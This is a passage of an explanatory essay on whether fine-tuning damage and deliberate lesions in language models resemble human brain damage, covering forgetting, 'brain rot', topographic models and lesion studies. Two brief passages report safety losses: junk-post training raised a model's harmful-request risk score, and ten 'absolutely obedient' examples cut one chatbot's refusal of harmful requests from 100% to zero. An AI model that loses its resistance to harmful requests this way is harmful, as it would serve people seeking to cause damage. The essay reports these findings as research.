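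| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The largest changes in the table are in length and formatting, and a shorter answer without bullet points isn't a deficit. Writing less may also explain some of the losses in ability. The models' reasoning had fewer steps after legal training, and a model that writes out fewer steps will probably make more mistakes in maths. The models' ability to answer questions about a supplied passage hardly changed.

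Other losses are harder to explain by brevity. The Llama models' scores on multilingual tests fell by up to 29.4%. The largest Qwen model's score on these tests fell by 16.4%, although its score on a standard knowledge test rose slightly.

The legal content doesn't seem to have caused the losses, since general-purpose training data did at least as much harm overall, though to somewhat different abilities. The type of training mattered more. Direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one, caused much milder losses. When Thede and colleagues used it after the legal training, the Llama models' loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Either most of the ability had survived, or the models had relearned it from the 126,000 new examples.

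Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with the versions they were made from. An average can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others keeps the same score. The researchers therefore counted the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. They subtracted the share that would change through lucky guessing alone:

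(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*k* − 1)

Here *p* and *q* are the accuracy before and after training, and *k* is the number of options. If a model scores 70% on four-option questions both times, luck alone would turn 3% of its answers from right to wrong.

Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, while models trained to reason often became much better at maths and logic. The losses were milder than those Thede and colleagues found, probably because Harmon and colleagues tested models that developers had chosen to release, whereas Thede and colleagues applied one fixed training recipe to every model.

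### "Brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social media posts harm language models, as many people fear they harm human readers. They used a collection of a million public posts from Twitter, now X. The "junk" posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts were over 100 tokens long and had none. The researchers trained copies of four models on about 1.2 million tokens of one kind or the other, then gave every copy the same short course in following instructions. These are the scores for a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

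| Test | Original | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions, answered directly | 47.5 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| The same questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Tracking variables in long texts (part of the test above) | 98.3 | 86.3 | 22.4 |
| Risk score for harmful requests (higher is worse) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

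The reasoning score fell steadily as the share of junk rose. The effect was smaller when Xing and colleagues had another model sort the posts by quality instead, and replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts removed most of that effect.

The damage from "brain rot" training was uneven. Compared with training on the control posts, training on junk lowered the model's score by 4.6 points on science questions that it answered directly and by 14.9 points when it was supposed to reason first. The model skipped the reasoning altogether in 84% of its errors on the reasoning version. Training on very short posts may have taught it to reply briefly, but length can't be the whole explanation, because choosing junk by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 points for choosing it by length alone.

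Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model. When they asked it to criticise and revise its own answers, it made more mistakes. When a stronger model criticised its answers instead, it largely stopped skipping its reasoning after six rounds and made far fewer mistakes. However, the stronger model's comments also supplied some of the missing logic and facts.

More training only partly repaired the models. The researchers used up to 50,000 instruction-following examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, and also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points worse than the original on science questions with reasoning, 9 points worse on long texts and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Judging by the table, training had recovered about 3 of the 20 points lost on reasoning, 14 of the 23 lost on long texts and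 10 of the 27 lost on harmful requests.

Xing and colleagues conclude that the model had deeply internalised the damage. But they deliberately used general-purpose data for the repair, so their result shows only that ordinary training doesn't undo the damage, which leaves open whether the model has lost the ability to reason.

### Lost, or only out of reach?

Neuropsychologists face the same question with patients who no longer seem to know what things are. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, compared people with semantic dementia, whose knowledge gradually decays, with people who had semantic aphasia. In semantic aphasia, a left-hemisphere stroke impairs understanding of both words and pictures. The knowledge seems to survive, but patients have trouble retrieving the part they need.

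Rogers and colleagues list several signs that distinguish the two. People with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same items in every test, lose unfamiliar items first, and get little help from hints. People with semantic aphasia may fail on an item in one test and pass in another. Familiarity affects their performance less, and a good hint often helps. Shown a squirrel, they may say "nuts", which suggests they still know something about squirrels.

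These signs don't identify one underlying fault. *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia* distinguishes between difficulty reaching meaning through one kind of input, such as spoken words, and difficulty controlling which meanings come to mind. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* reports that no existing theory explains all the symptoms of failed access.

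The simplest way to test whether a model still has an ability it seems to have lost is to change the prompt, which is like giving a patient a hint. In 2023 Suhas Kotha and colleagues argued that fine-tuning often skews a model's inference about which task it faces, while leaving the ability intact. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in models specialised for writing code. When asked about a US president, such a model might answer and then continue with computer code, which made the answer hard to extract. Adding a few examples of the expected format to the prompt reduced the problem.

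But success after a hint doesn't measure how much knowledge has survived. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes models trained to forget one algorithm at a time, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models could reinvent the missing one without hints, although they still did well on broader reasoning tests. Detailed hints helped considerably. But with those hints, a Qwen model reinvented one algorithm in 37.5% of attempts after the training meant to remove it, compared with only 0.8% before.

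Another test is to measure how much training restores a lost ability. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

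To find out what had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retrained after the first 150 steps of training on new people, and 96% when retrained after all of that training.

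Fast relearning is weaker evidence that an ability survived when the behaviour is easy to teach. Zheng and colleagues trained a chatbot on ten examples that made it "absolutely obedient", and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals raised that share to about 99%. The chatbot may have kept its original ability to recognise harmful requests, or it may just have learned to refuse more often. Testing it on harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations.

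Researchers can also look for the missing knowledge inside a model, which they can't do with a patient. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as a person's hometown, the two groups' answers came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from group B's lists. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as the same training continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw group A again, so the knowledge that returned must have survived the collapse.

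Overlap between old and new items explains the collapse. Questions about hometowns have much in common, whoever they are about. If *α* is the strength of this common part, a step of early training moves the model's internal representation of every old fact by roughly:

−*ηα* × (average error on the new facts)

The model's outputs for the old facts all shift in the same direction, towards B's list of answers, so the differences between those facts remain. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this average shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline was left. That decline came from smaller changes that differed from fact to fact and that no single correction could undo.

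Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, a one-billion-weight model trained on real text. After fine-tuning it on new facts, they removed the largest single pattern of change from each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, whereas removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When the new facts concerned real products, the edit restored most of the old facts even though they had never returned during training. A loss that persists through a great deal of training can therefore still be a failure of access. This weakens the case for calling "brain rot" permanent, though the team studied only facts, and only one model trained on real text.

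### A deficit, or a narrower range of behaviour?

Fine-tuning can probably produce a double dissociation almost at will. If one copy of McCloskey and Cohen's network is trained on the ones addition facts and then the twos, and another copy in the opposite order, each should fail at what the other can do. That would pass Shallice's stricter test. But both copies may use the same weights for both tasks, so the dissociation would depend on which task came last and would not show that the tasks rely on separate parts. Neuropsychologists avoid this problem by assuming subtractivity, which means that damage only removes parts of the system. Fine-tuning violates this assumption because it adds something new.

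Most of the losses described above, such as shorter answers, skipped reasoning and stray computer code, look more like narrower default behaviour than like deficits. The slow decline that Palit and colleagues measured and the gaps in cultural knowledge that Harmon and colleagues found are better candidates for real loss. But losing scattered facts isn't the same as losing a whole ability, as happens in semantic dementia, which affects every kind of concept. A comparable result in a model would need failures on the same items across different prompts, hints and answer formats.

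After training on junk posts, the model's score for tracking variables fell from 86.3 to 22.4. This drop is the strongest candidate for a lost faculty because it resembles a failure of working memory. But the model has to list every variable that has a certain value, and a model that tends to reply briefly might stop too soon. Xing and colleagues tried their repairs by criticism only on the science questions. If the model also failed when it could choose the right list from several options, a memory deficit would be more likely. So far, the fine-tuning results modestly support claim (a), that damage can impair one ability and spare another, but they give very little support to claim (b), that the abilities match human faculties.

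### Retraining after a lesion

Fine-tuning can also be a treatment. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1992) describes EE, a postal worker who, after a fall, had trouble getting from written words to their meanings. Max Coltheart and Sally Byng had him study 12 irregular words, such as "bough", on cards with pictures that illustrated their meanings. He improved from reading four of these words to reading all 12, and from one to seven on 12 similar words he hadn't practised.

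Plaut found a possible explanation in a version of Hinton and Shallice's reading network. He damaged it until it read only about 20% of its words correctly, then retrained it on half of them. Accuracy on the other half rose to 68% when the damage was in the clean-up loop, but didn't improve when the damage was close to the letters. The clean-up loop processes words with similar meanings in similar ways, so relearning one word can help with others, while the connections near the letters have no such regularity to relearn.

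Improvement on unpractised items can be recovery, which depends on what the network originally learned, or generalisation, which doesn't. Atkins and Murre (1998) draw this distinction in *Recovery of Unrehearsed Items in Connectionist Models*. They found that recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their old values.

*Bridging Brains and Models*, an August 2025 study, examined damage to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers disabled its experts one at a time and ranked them by how much each mattered for grammar and for meaning, setting aside a few that mattered greatly for both. In one copy of the model, they overwrote the top 10% of the grammar experts with random weights. In another, they did the same to the top 20% of the meaning experts. They then froze the damaged experts so that training could not repair them, and retrained the rest of the model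 on everyday written conversations.

| Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (choosing the correct sentence) | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 44% |
| Meaning (correlation with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are) | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 25% |

The study's headline figure, a recovery of over 40%, therefore applies only to grammar. Retraining on the same kinds of items as the tests raised the scores to 98.9% for grammar and 0.62 for meaning. Both are higher than before the damage, so the model learned something new, though it may also have recovered some of what it lost.

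Even the gains from conversation could be new learning, since an undamaged copy might also have improved with the same training. The researchers report each damaged copy's score only for the ability they targeted, so we can't tell whether the other ability was spared.

The retraining lacked much of what human rehabilitation involves. According to *Multisensory cueing facilitates naming in aphasia*, standard naming therapy uses cues designed for different stages of finding and producing a word. A therapist can choose cues to suit the stage that has failed, but the researchers retrained the model on the same conversations whichever experts they had damaged. Patients also practise by trying to speak and finding out whether others understand them, while the model only had to predict the next token of other people's conversations. The training algorithm then calculated a precise correction for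 every weight that wasn't frozen. A therapist can't correct a brain that way, and most people with aphasia after a stroke never recover completely.

Brains also change without therapy. *Rehabilitation of brain damage* (1999) proposes that a damaged circuit can recover unaided if it has lost few connections, but that a major loss is permanent, so patients must find other ways to do the task. A language model's later layers can compensate for damage within a single run, but its weights don't change until someone trains it again.

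Relearning may partly account for some of the dissociations seen in patients. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2005) investigated this in *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage* by damaging a reading network and retraining it to see whether it would develop the error pattern of surface dyslexia. Most researchers who lesion language models test them immediately, but K.F.'s brain had had years to adapt, so a retrained model might be a fairer comparison.

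## What difference does it make that models have no blood supply, spatial layout or childhood?

A language model has no blood supply, its neurons have no positions in space, and it had no childhood. Each absence could count against a different claim: (a) that damage to a model can impair one ability and spare another, (b) that the impaired abilities match human faculties, or (c) that the deficits combine into the syndromes seen in patients. Researchers can study some of these differences by giving a model a spatial layout, training chosen abilities into chosen parts of it, or damaging it before it has learned anything.

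### Neurons without neighbours

A stroke destroys tissue that lies together, and neurons that lie together in the cortex tend to respond to similar things. Neither fact has a counterpart in an ordinary transformer. A feed-forward component with *n* neurons produces the sum:

*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here each *a* is a neuron's activation and each *v* is the list of weights that lead out of that neuron. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping neuron 3 with neuron 9,000, along with all their weights, would not change the model's answers. The same is true of swapping experts within a mixture-of-experts layer. Two neurons in a layer therefore can't be neighbours in any meaningful sense.

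A transformer does have some structure. Each layer works on the output of earlier ones, so the order of the layers matters, and attention and feed-forward components have different functions. Depth also separates abilities to some extent, since Han and colleagues found that only language neurons were common in the early layers. But within a layer, the neurons for grammar could be anywhere.

A model's neurons have no spatial layout, so if 100 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer matter for grammar, destroying neurons 1 to 500 would hit about five of them, just as a random lesion of that size would. If the 100 neurons lay side by side on a sheet of tissue, one lesion of 500 neurons could destroy them all. A stroke can therefore reveal a dissociation only if the tissue for each ability is reasonably compact. Researchers who lesion a model can pick out scattered neurons one by one, as Han and colleagues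 did, so they don't need the neurons to be close together. The lack of a layout doesn't undermine claim (a), but it helps explain why lesions made without regard to what the neurons do are seldom selective.

These differences threaten claim (c). If patients' symptoms occur together partly because one artery feeds neighbouring brain areas, a language model can't reproduce that part of the pattern, because it has no neighbouring areas.

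### Giving a model a layout

Brains probably keep related neurons together because long connections take up space and use energy. Transformers don't have this constraint, so researchers who want a spatial layout have to build one in. Networks with such a layout are called topographic models.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small language model with 12 layers. They placed the 784 numbers that each attention or feed-forward component produces on a grid of 28 by 28 positions. The model had to predict the next token as usual, but training also penalised disorder on each grid:

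spatial loss = ½(1 − corr(*r*, *d*))

Here *r* is the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, and *d* is the inverse of the distance between the two units. The loss is near 0 when the closest pairs also have the most similar activations, and about 0.5 when distance and similarity are unrelated. To save computing time, Rathi and colleagues compared units only within small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods.

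The finished model had clusters of units that preferred verbs and others that preferred nouns. On a clustering scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary model trained without the spatial loss and 0.96 for human brain scans. When the researchers blurred the model's activity to imitate a scanner, its score rose to 0.81. But blurring also raised the ordinary model's score from 0.11 to 0.60, so much of the clustering in a brain scan may come from the scanner.

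Nouns and verbs separated well when they were concrete (0.80) but poorly when they were abstract (0.23), which agrees with a study of people. With the spatial layout, the model chose the grammatical sentence in 71% of pairs, compared with 76% for the ordinary model, but it did slightly better on a set of language-understanding tasks.

Which units end up near each other may depend on how researchers impose the layout. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a transformer that gets its layout from local connections instead of a spatial loss. When Rathi and colleagues tested it, they found clusters for language but few or no units with a reliable preference for nouns or verbs. It also differed from the spatial-loss model in training text and design, so the layout method may not be the only reason for the different results.

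TopoLM has a separate grid for every component, and Rathi and colleagues shuffled the positions from one grid to the next so that the model couldn't keep the loss low by copying one pattern through all its layers. A patch of damage on one grid therefore has no corresponding patch on the next, which the researchers call a limitation for simulating interference with brain tissue.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) removed that limitation in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They took a trained model with 3 billion weights that accepts video, sound and text, and arranged all its layers on one sheet. The parts for vision and hearing lie side by side, with the part for language above them. After they fine-tuned the model on 4,364 videos with a similar spatial loss, the sheet had regions that responded most strongly to faces, scenes,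 written words and speech. The language part had regions for sentences and arithmetic, and weaker selectivity for other people's beliefs.

The new model, Topo-Omni, scored 43.8% on a test that combines pictures, sound and text. A copy with the same fine-tuning but no spatial loss term scored 43.7%. The two models predicted people's brain activity equally well in 11 of 12 visual areas. So a spatial layout can be added to a trained model with almost no effect on its performance, which suggests that the lack of a layout doesn't deprive ordinary models of any important ability.

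The way AlKhamissi and colleagues added the layout may explain this. After each layer, a table of trainable weights converts the model's vector into activity on the sheet, and a second table converts it back. The sheet may largely rearrange specialisations that the model already had.

### Lesions on a sheet

AlKhamissi and colleagues then suppressed the 10% of units in the vision part that were most selective for faces. The model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces, but could still identify most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected its ability to identify faces.

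This is a clear single dissociation, and the other lesions show that not all damage to vision impairs face recognition. A double dissociation would also require a lesion, such as one to the scene units, that impairs scene recognition more than face recognition.

The result is weaker evidence about strokes than it might seem. The researchers took the difference between the face units' average activity for faces and for everything else, and subtracted it from the units' activity. This pushes the units towards signalling that no face is present, rather than silencing them. Like the swapped activations in Han's main experiment, it adds misleading information as well as removing useful information. The researchers also chose units by their preference for faces, which left less selective units in between intact, whereas a stroke would have destroyed the whole patch. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge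 that researchers can make similar lesions in models without a spatial layout.

A spatial penalty doesn't guarantee compact regions, either. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained image-recognition transformers with a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring units:

penalty = *α* Σ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖²

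The sum covers all pairs of neighbours, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. For each of 20 kinds of image, the researchers found the 16 units that responded most. They copied those units' activations from an image of that kind into a run on a different image and measured how much the model's output changed. With the strongest penalty, the 16 units had 2.79 times as much effect as 16 random ones, compared with 1.68 times in a model without the penalty.

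The important units had become more influential but had barely clustered. They were 9.9 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.6 for 16 randomly chosen units, so a round patch of damage would miss most of them. Imitating a stroke therefore requires first checking that the model's regions are compact enough for a stroke to hit.

The closest thing to damage by location comes from models of monkeys' vision. Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, simulated four experiments in which neuroscientists had either suppressed neurons in a small area of a monkey's visual cortex, with light or the drug muscimol, or stimulated them electrically. In the simulations, how much a unit's activity changed depended on its position on the model's sheet of units, regardless of what it normally responded to.

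A topographic model reproduced the main pattern of all five results from those experiments, including greater difficulty in telling male from female faces. A model whose units had random positions reproduced only one. Layout therefore affects which abilities local interference impairs. In monkeys, too, the problems caused by silencing each of two sites are more similar when the sites are close together. The model with random positions was also trained without a spatial loss, so it may have differed in more than its layout. Shuffling the positions of the topographic model's units would be a cleaner control.

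All these lesions concern vision. Topo-Omni also has language and arithmetic regions on the same sheet, so a natural next step would be to destroy a whole patch of each.

### An artificial artery

Roll and colleagues may have found no human-like syndromes because none of their lesions were shaped like the damage from a stroke. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a topographic language model an artificial blood supply.

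Parts of the method already exist. *A Lesion-aware Edge-based Graph Neural Network for Predicting Language Ability* (2024) describes adding artificial strokes to brain scans of healthy people to train a program that predicts the language scores of people with aphasia. Each artificial stroke was a continuous patch in the left hemisphere that covered between 5% and 20% of one artery's territory and did not extend into another's.

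Damage could also fade towards the edge of the patch. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used such a rule for electrical stimulation, and a version for damage would be:

damage = *s* × e^(−*d*/*λ*)

Here *s* is the severity at the centre, *d* is the distance from the centre, and *λ* sets how far the damage spreads. With *λ* at 5 grid steps, a unit 5 steps away would receive 37% of the full damage, and a unit 15 steps away 5%. In Mehrer and colleagues' experiments, the changes in behaviour that their model predicted correlated at 0.53 with the actual changes in two monkeys' choices. They stimulated tissue rather than destroying it, but the result suggests that distance on a model's sheet can correspond to something in a real brain.

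The experiment might go as follows:

1. Train several copies of a topographic language model from different random starting weights, and check that its regions are compact.
2. Draw a branching tree of "arteries" over the sheet, so that every unit belongs to one branch.
3. Block a branch at a random point in each of many fresh copies, and damage everything beyond the blockage.
4. Test each damaged copy for grammar, comprehension, naming, arithmetic and other abilities, and record which deficits occur together.
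5. Repeat the experiment with a different tree on the same trained models.

The last step matters most. Imagine that the sheet has four regions in a square, with grammar and meaning in the top row and arithmetic and spelling below them. Vertical arteries would feed grammar together with arithmetic, and meaning together with spelling. Horizontal ones would feed grammar together with meaning, and arithmetic together with spelling. Suppose that, of 100 strokes, 40 destroy one territory, 40 destroy the other and 20 miss all four regions. The association between deficits, measured with the phi coefficient that Roll and colleagues used, would then be:

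| Pair of deficits | Vertical arteries | Horizontal arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and arithmetic | 1 | −0.67 |
| Grammar and meaning | −0.67 | 1 |

The model is the same in both columns, so if a set of deficits changes with the tree of blood vessels, the blood supply produced that set. If grammar and naming failed together under every tree, they would probably depend on each other or on a shared part of the model. Real lesions would be less tidy than these, and researchers would need to compare lesions of equal severity.

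Two controls would help. Researchers could destroy the same number of units at scattered positions. They could also destroy patches as before but shuffle the units' positions first, which would remove the layout and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

If syndromes appeared only with intact layouts and arteries, their absence from Roll's models would no longer suggest that those models process language very differently from people. But the syndromes would probably not be Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The designers of Topo-Omni placed vision beside hearing and below language on its sheet, which has no hemispheres, folds or area that controls an arm. Blocking even a perfect artificial artery would damage whichever functions happen to be neighbours on this sheet, so the experiment could support claim (c) in general without reproducing any syndrome a clinician would recognise.

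### Training abilities into chosen places

Some researchers have tried to give models human-like parts directly. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) converted small language models into mixtures of four experts per layer, each standing for a network in the human brain. The language expert represents the language areas, the logic expert areas that are more active during difficult problems, the social expert areas that help people understand others' thoughts, and the "world" expert a network involved in memory and imagination.

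Training had three stages. First, the researchers collected 3,055 questions with worked answers, about a third each on logic, social life and general knowledge. Another language model labelled every phrase in the answers with one of the four experts, and each expert trained only on its own phrases. This resembles gradient routing, in which researchers decide which weights each piece of training data may change. In the second stage, they froze the experts and trained the router to choose among them. Finally, they trained the whole model on a large collection of ordinary instructions, without any constraint to keep the experts specialised.

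Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the project page for the later conference version, reports the same pattern in models with 1 and 3 billion weights. The effects were less selective on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. For instance, removing the world expert also considerably lowered scores on social questions.

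Removing the language expert lowered performance on nearly everything, usually to the level of guessing, though performance fell less on a mathematics test written largely in symbols. The model sends most tokens to the language expert in its early layers, so without that expert it presumably can't interpret a question. By contrast, some patients with severe aphasia can still calculate and reason. Removing the language expert only from the later layers, after the model has processed the question, would be a fairer comparison.

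AlKhamissi and colleagues also ran the kind of localisers used on brains on the finished models. The language localiser mostly picked out units in the language expert, and the arithmetic localiser mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The theory-of-mind localiser failed to find the social expert, perhaps because it used so few stories.

These results support claim (a) for a model designed to have separate parts. They are weak evidence for claim (b), because the researchers chose the human faculties in advance and labelled the training data to match. The experiment shows that a language model can work well with a roughly human division of labour, but not that a model would develop this division without being designed to.

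Experts that develop without such labels may be much less specialised than they look. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports on Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts. The router's choices suggested families of experts for different purposes, but most of this apparent modularity disappeared in a causal test specified in advance. A router may send mathematics to certain experts even though others could handle it nearly as well. This is a reason for caution about OLMoE too, where the Broca and Wernicke lesions seemed more distinct than in the matching dense model.

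### Does a model have a childhood?

Before training, the neurons in a layer are largely interchangeable. Their starting weights are random draws from the same range, so none is much better suited to learning arithmetic than the rest. If researchers identified a trained model's arithmetic neurons, deleted the same neurons from its untrained version and trained it again, it would probably learn arithmetic with other neurons. Deleting them after training would impair its arithmetic. Similarly, losing the left hemisphere harms an adult's language far more than a young child's.

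Selective deficits are therefore possible only because training makes neurons different from one another. In this sense a model does develop, and claim (a) depends on that development. The comparison with children isn't exact, because a newborn's brain is not uniform. Most people end up with language in the left hemisphere, which would be unlikely if every part of the cortex had started out the same.

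A model should also acquire abilities in a rough order during training. If a share *f* of the examples call for some skill, and each of them improves it a little, average progress per step is proportional to *f*. A large share of English sentences require subject-verb agreement, whereas a minor poet's birthplace may appear on only a handful of pages among billions. We would expect a model to learn agreement long before the birthplace, and to answer questions that combine several rare facts later still. Frequency can't be the only influence, however, because some skills are harder than others.

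Researchers can follow this development by saving copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and testing each one. They could also look for specialised neurons in each checkpoint. If an ability appeared before its neurons became specialised, specialisation might refine the ability without being required for it. Comparing GPT-2 with larger models can't settle this, because GPT-2 is not an early stage of a larger model.

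AlKhamissi and colleagues followed checkpoints through the last stage of training their four-expert model. Routing on a test of empathy hardly changed, although nothing in that stage required the experts to stay specialised. A few thousand examples at the start had established the specialisation, and it lasted through much more training.

That result shows only that early training lasted, though it resembles a critical period, a stretch of development when experience has effects it can't have later. To demonstrate a critical period, the researchers would have to give another copy the same 3,055 examples at the end and find that they had less effect. The underlying language model had also finished its main training before the experts existed, so even the earliest expert training came late in the model's development. Topo-Omni is some evidence against a critical period, since a layout imposed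 on a finished model still produced clear regions.

Models can become harder to change as they learn, often because their training schedule is designed to have that effect. Rathi and colleagues, for example, gradually reduced the size of the training steps after a brief warm-up, so late examples altered TopoLM's weights less than early ones. A network trained this way might seem to have a critical period that is actually caused by the schedule. Repeating the training with steps of constant size would test this. Not all loss of flexibility comes from the schedule, though. Marek's more heavily trained model, for instance, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

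Layout can also affect how a network adapts to damage. *Multi-scale metrics and self-organizing maps* (2018) describes a simulated stroke in a small network whose units arrange themselves to match the structure of their input. The researcher deleted a group of units from the middle of the map and let the rest keep learning. Units from five other groups took over the input that the deleted units had handled, and two of those groups ended up split between their old input and the new. In other runs this takeover sometimes failed, as recovery sometimes does in patients. A transformer has no adjacent units to take over, and retraining it after a lesion can produce useful changes in any weights that the training is free to adjust.

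The differences between a child's development and a model's training matter most for claim (b). Children learn words while they see, handle and want the things the words name, and they learn from people who respond to them. Their brains grow and rewire as they learn. A language model is full-sized from the first training step, and its developers usually shuffle the training text, so a single step may include both a legal contract and a nursery rhyme.

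Naming an object, defining a word and translating it are quite different activities for a person, and brain damage can affect them differently. For a model that learns only from text, all three may be much the same kind of prediction. The abilities that a model can lose separately may well differ, therefore, from those that a person can. Because people and models learn so differently, it is more interesting when these abilities do match, as language and formal reasoning seem to in Han's models.

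### Gaps in undamaged models

Researchers sometimes give neuropsychological tests to undamaged models. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan used the Stroop task. In this task, a person sees colour words such as "BLUE" printed in red ink and has to name the ink's colour. Reading is so automatic that people have to suppress the urge to say "blue".

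Patel and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of lists of up to 40 such words. GPT-4o named the ink color correctly 91% of the time on lists of five words, but only 1% of the time on lists of 20 or 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate on somewhat longer lists, but fell to 10% with 40 words. On the long lists, both models reverted to reading the words instead of naming the ink color.

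The study included a good control, in which the lists contained strings of the letter X instead of words. The models named the colours in these lists almost perfectly, so they could see the colours and keep their place in a list. Like K.F.'s tapping test, this control narrows down the problem, in this case to the conflict between reading and naming colours. But the task with conflicting words is also harder, for people as well as models, and the result is only a single dissociation.

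Patel and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and suppress a stronger response. Patel accepts that models could probably handle longer lists with more training, but considers this practice at one task rather than general control. When models wrote code to analyse the picture, they tended to solve the task perfectly, but Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

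It is doubtful whether such a failure is a deficit in the sense that applies to patients. K.F. had presumably lost an ability, whereas someone who was never taught to read doesn't have alexia, the loss of reading after brain damage. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had never done better on long Stroop lists.

A developmental disorder is a closer parallel. Clinicians diagnose dyslexia in children who never lost the ability to read but have unusual trouble learning it, compared with children of the same age who have had similar teaching. The equivalent comparison for a model would be with other copies of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If 19 out of 20 copies learned the Stroop task and one didn't, that copy would have something like a developmental deficit. If all 20 failed, the failure would be a limit of the design or the training rather than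 a deficit, just as people's inability to hear ultrasound isn't a deficit.

The absence of an ability in an intact model also can't show which parts support which abilities, since every part is still there. But it can prevent researchers from using a lesion to find the parts that support that ability, because a model can't lose an ability it never acquired.
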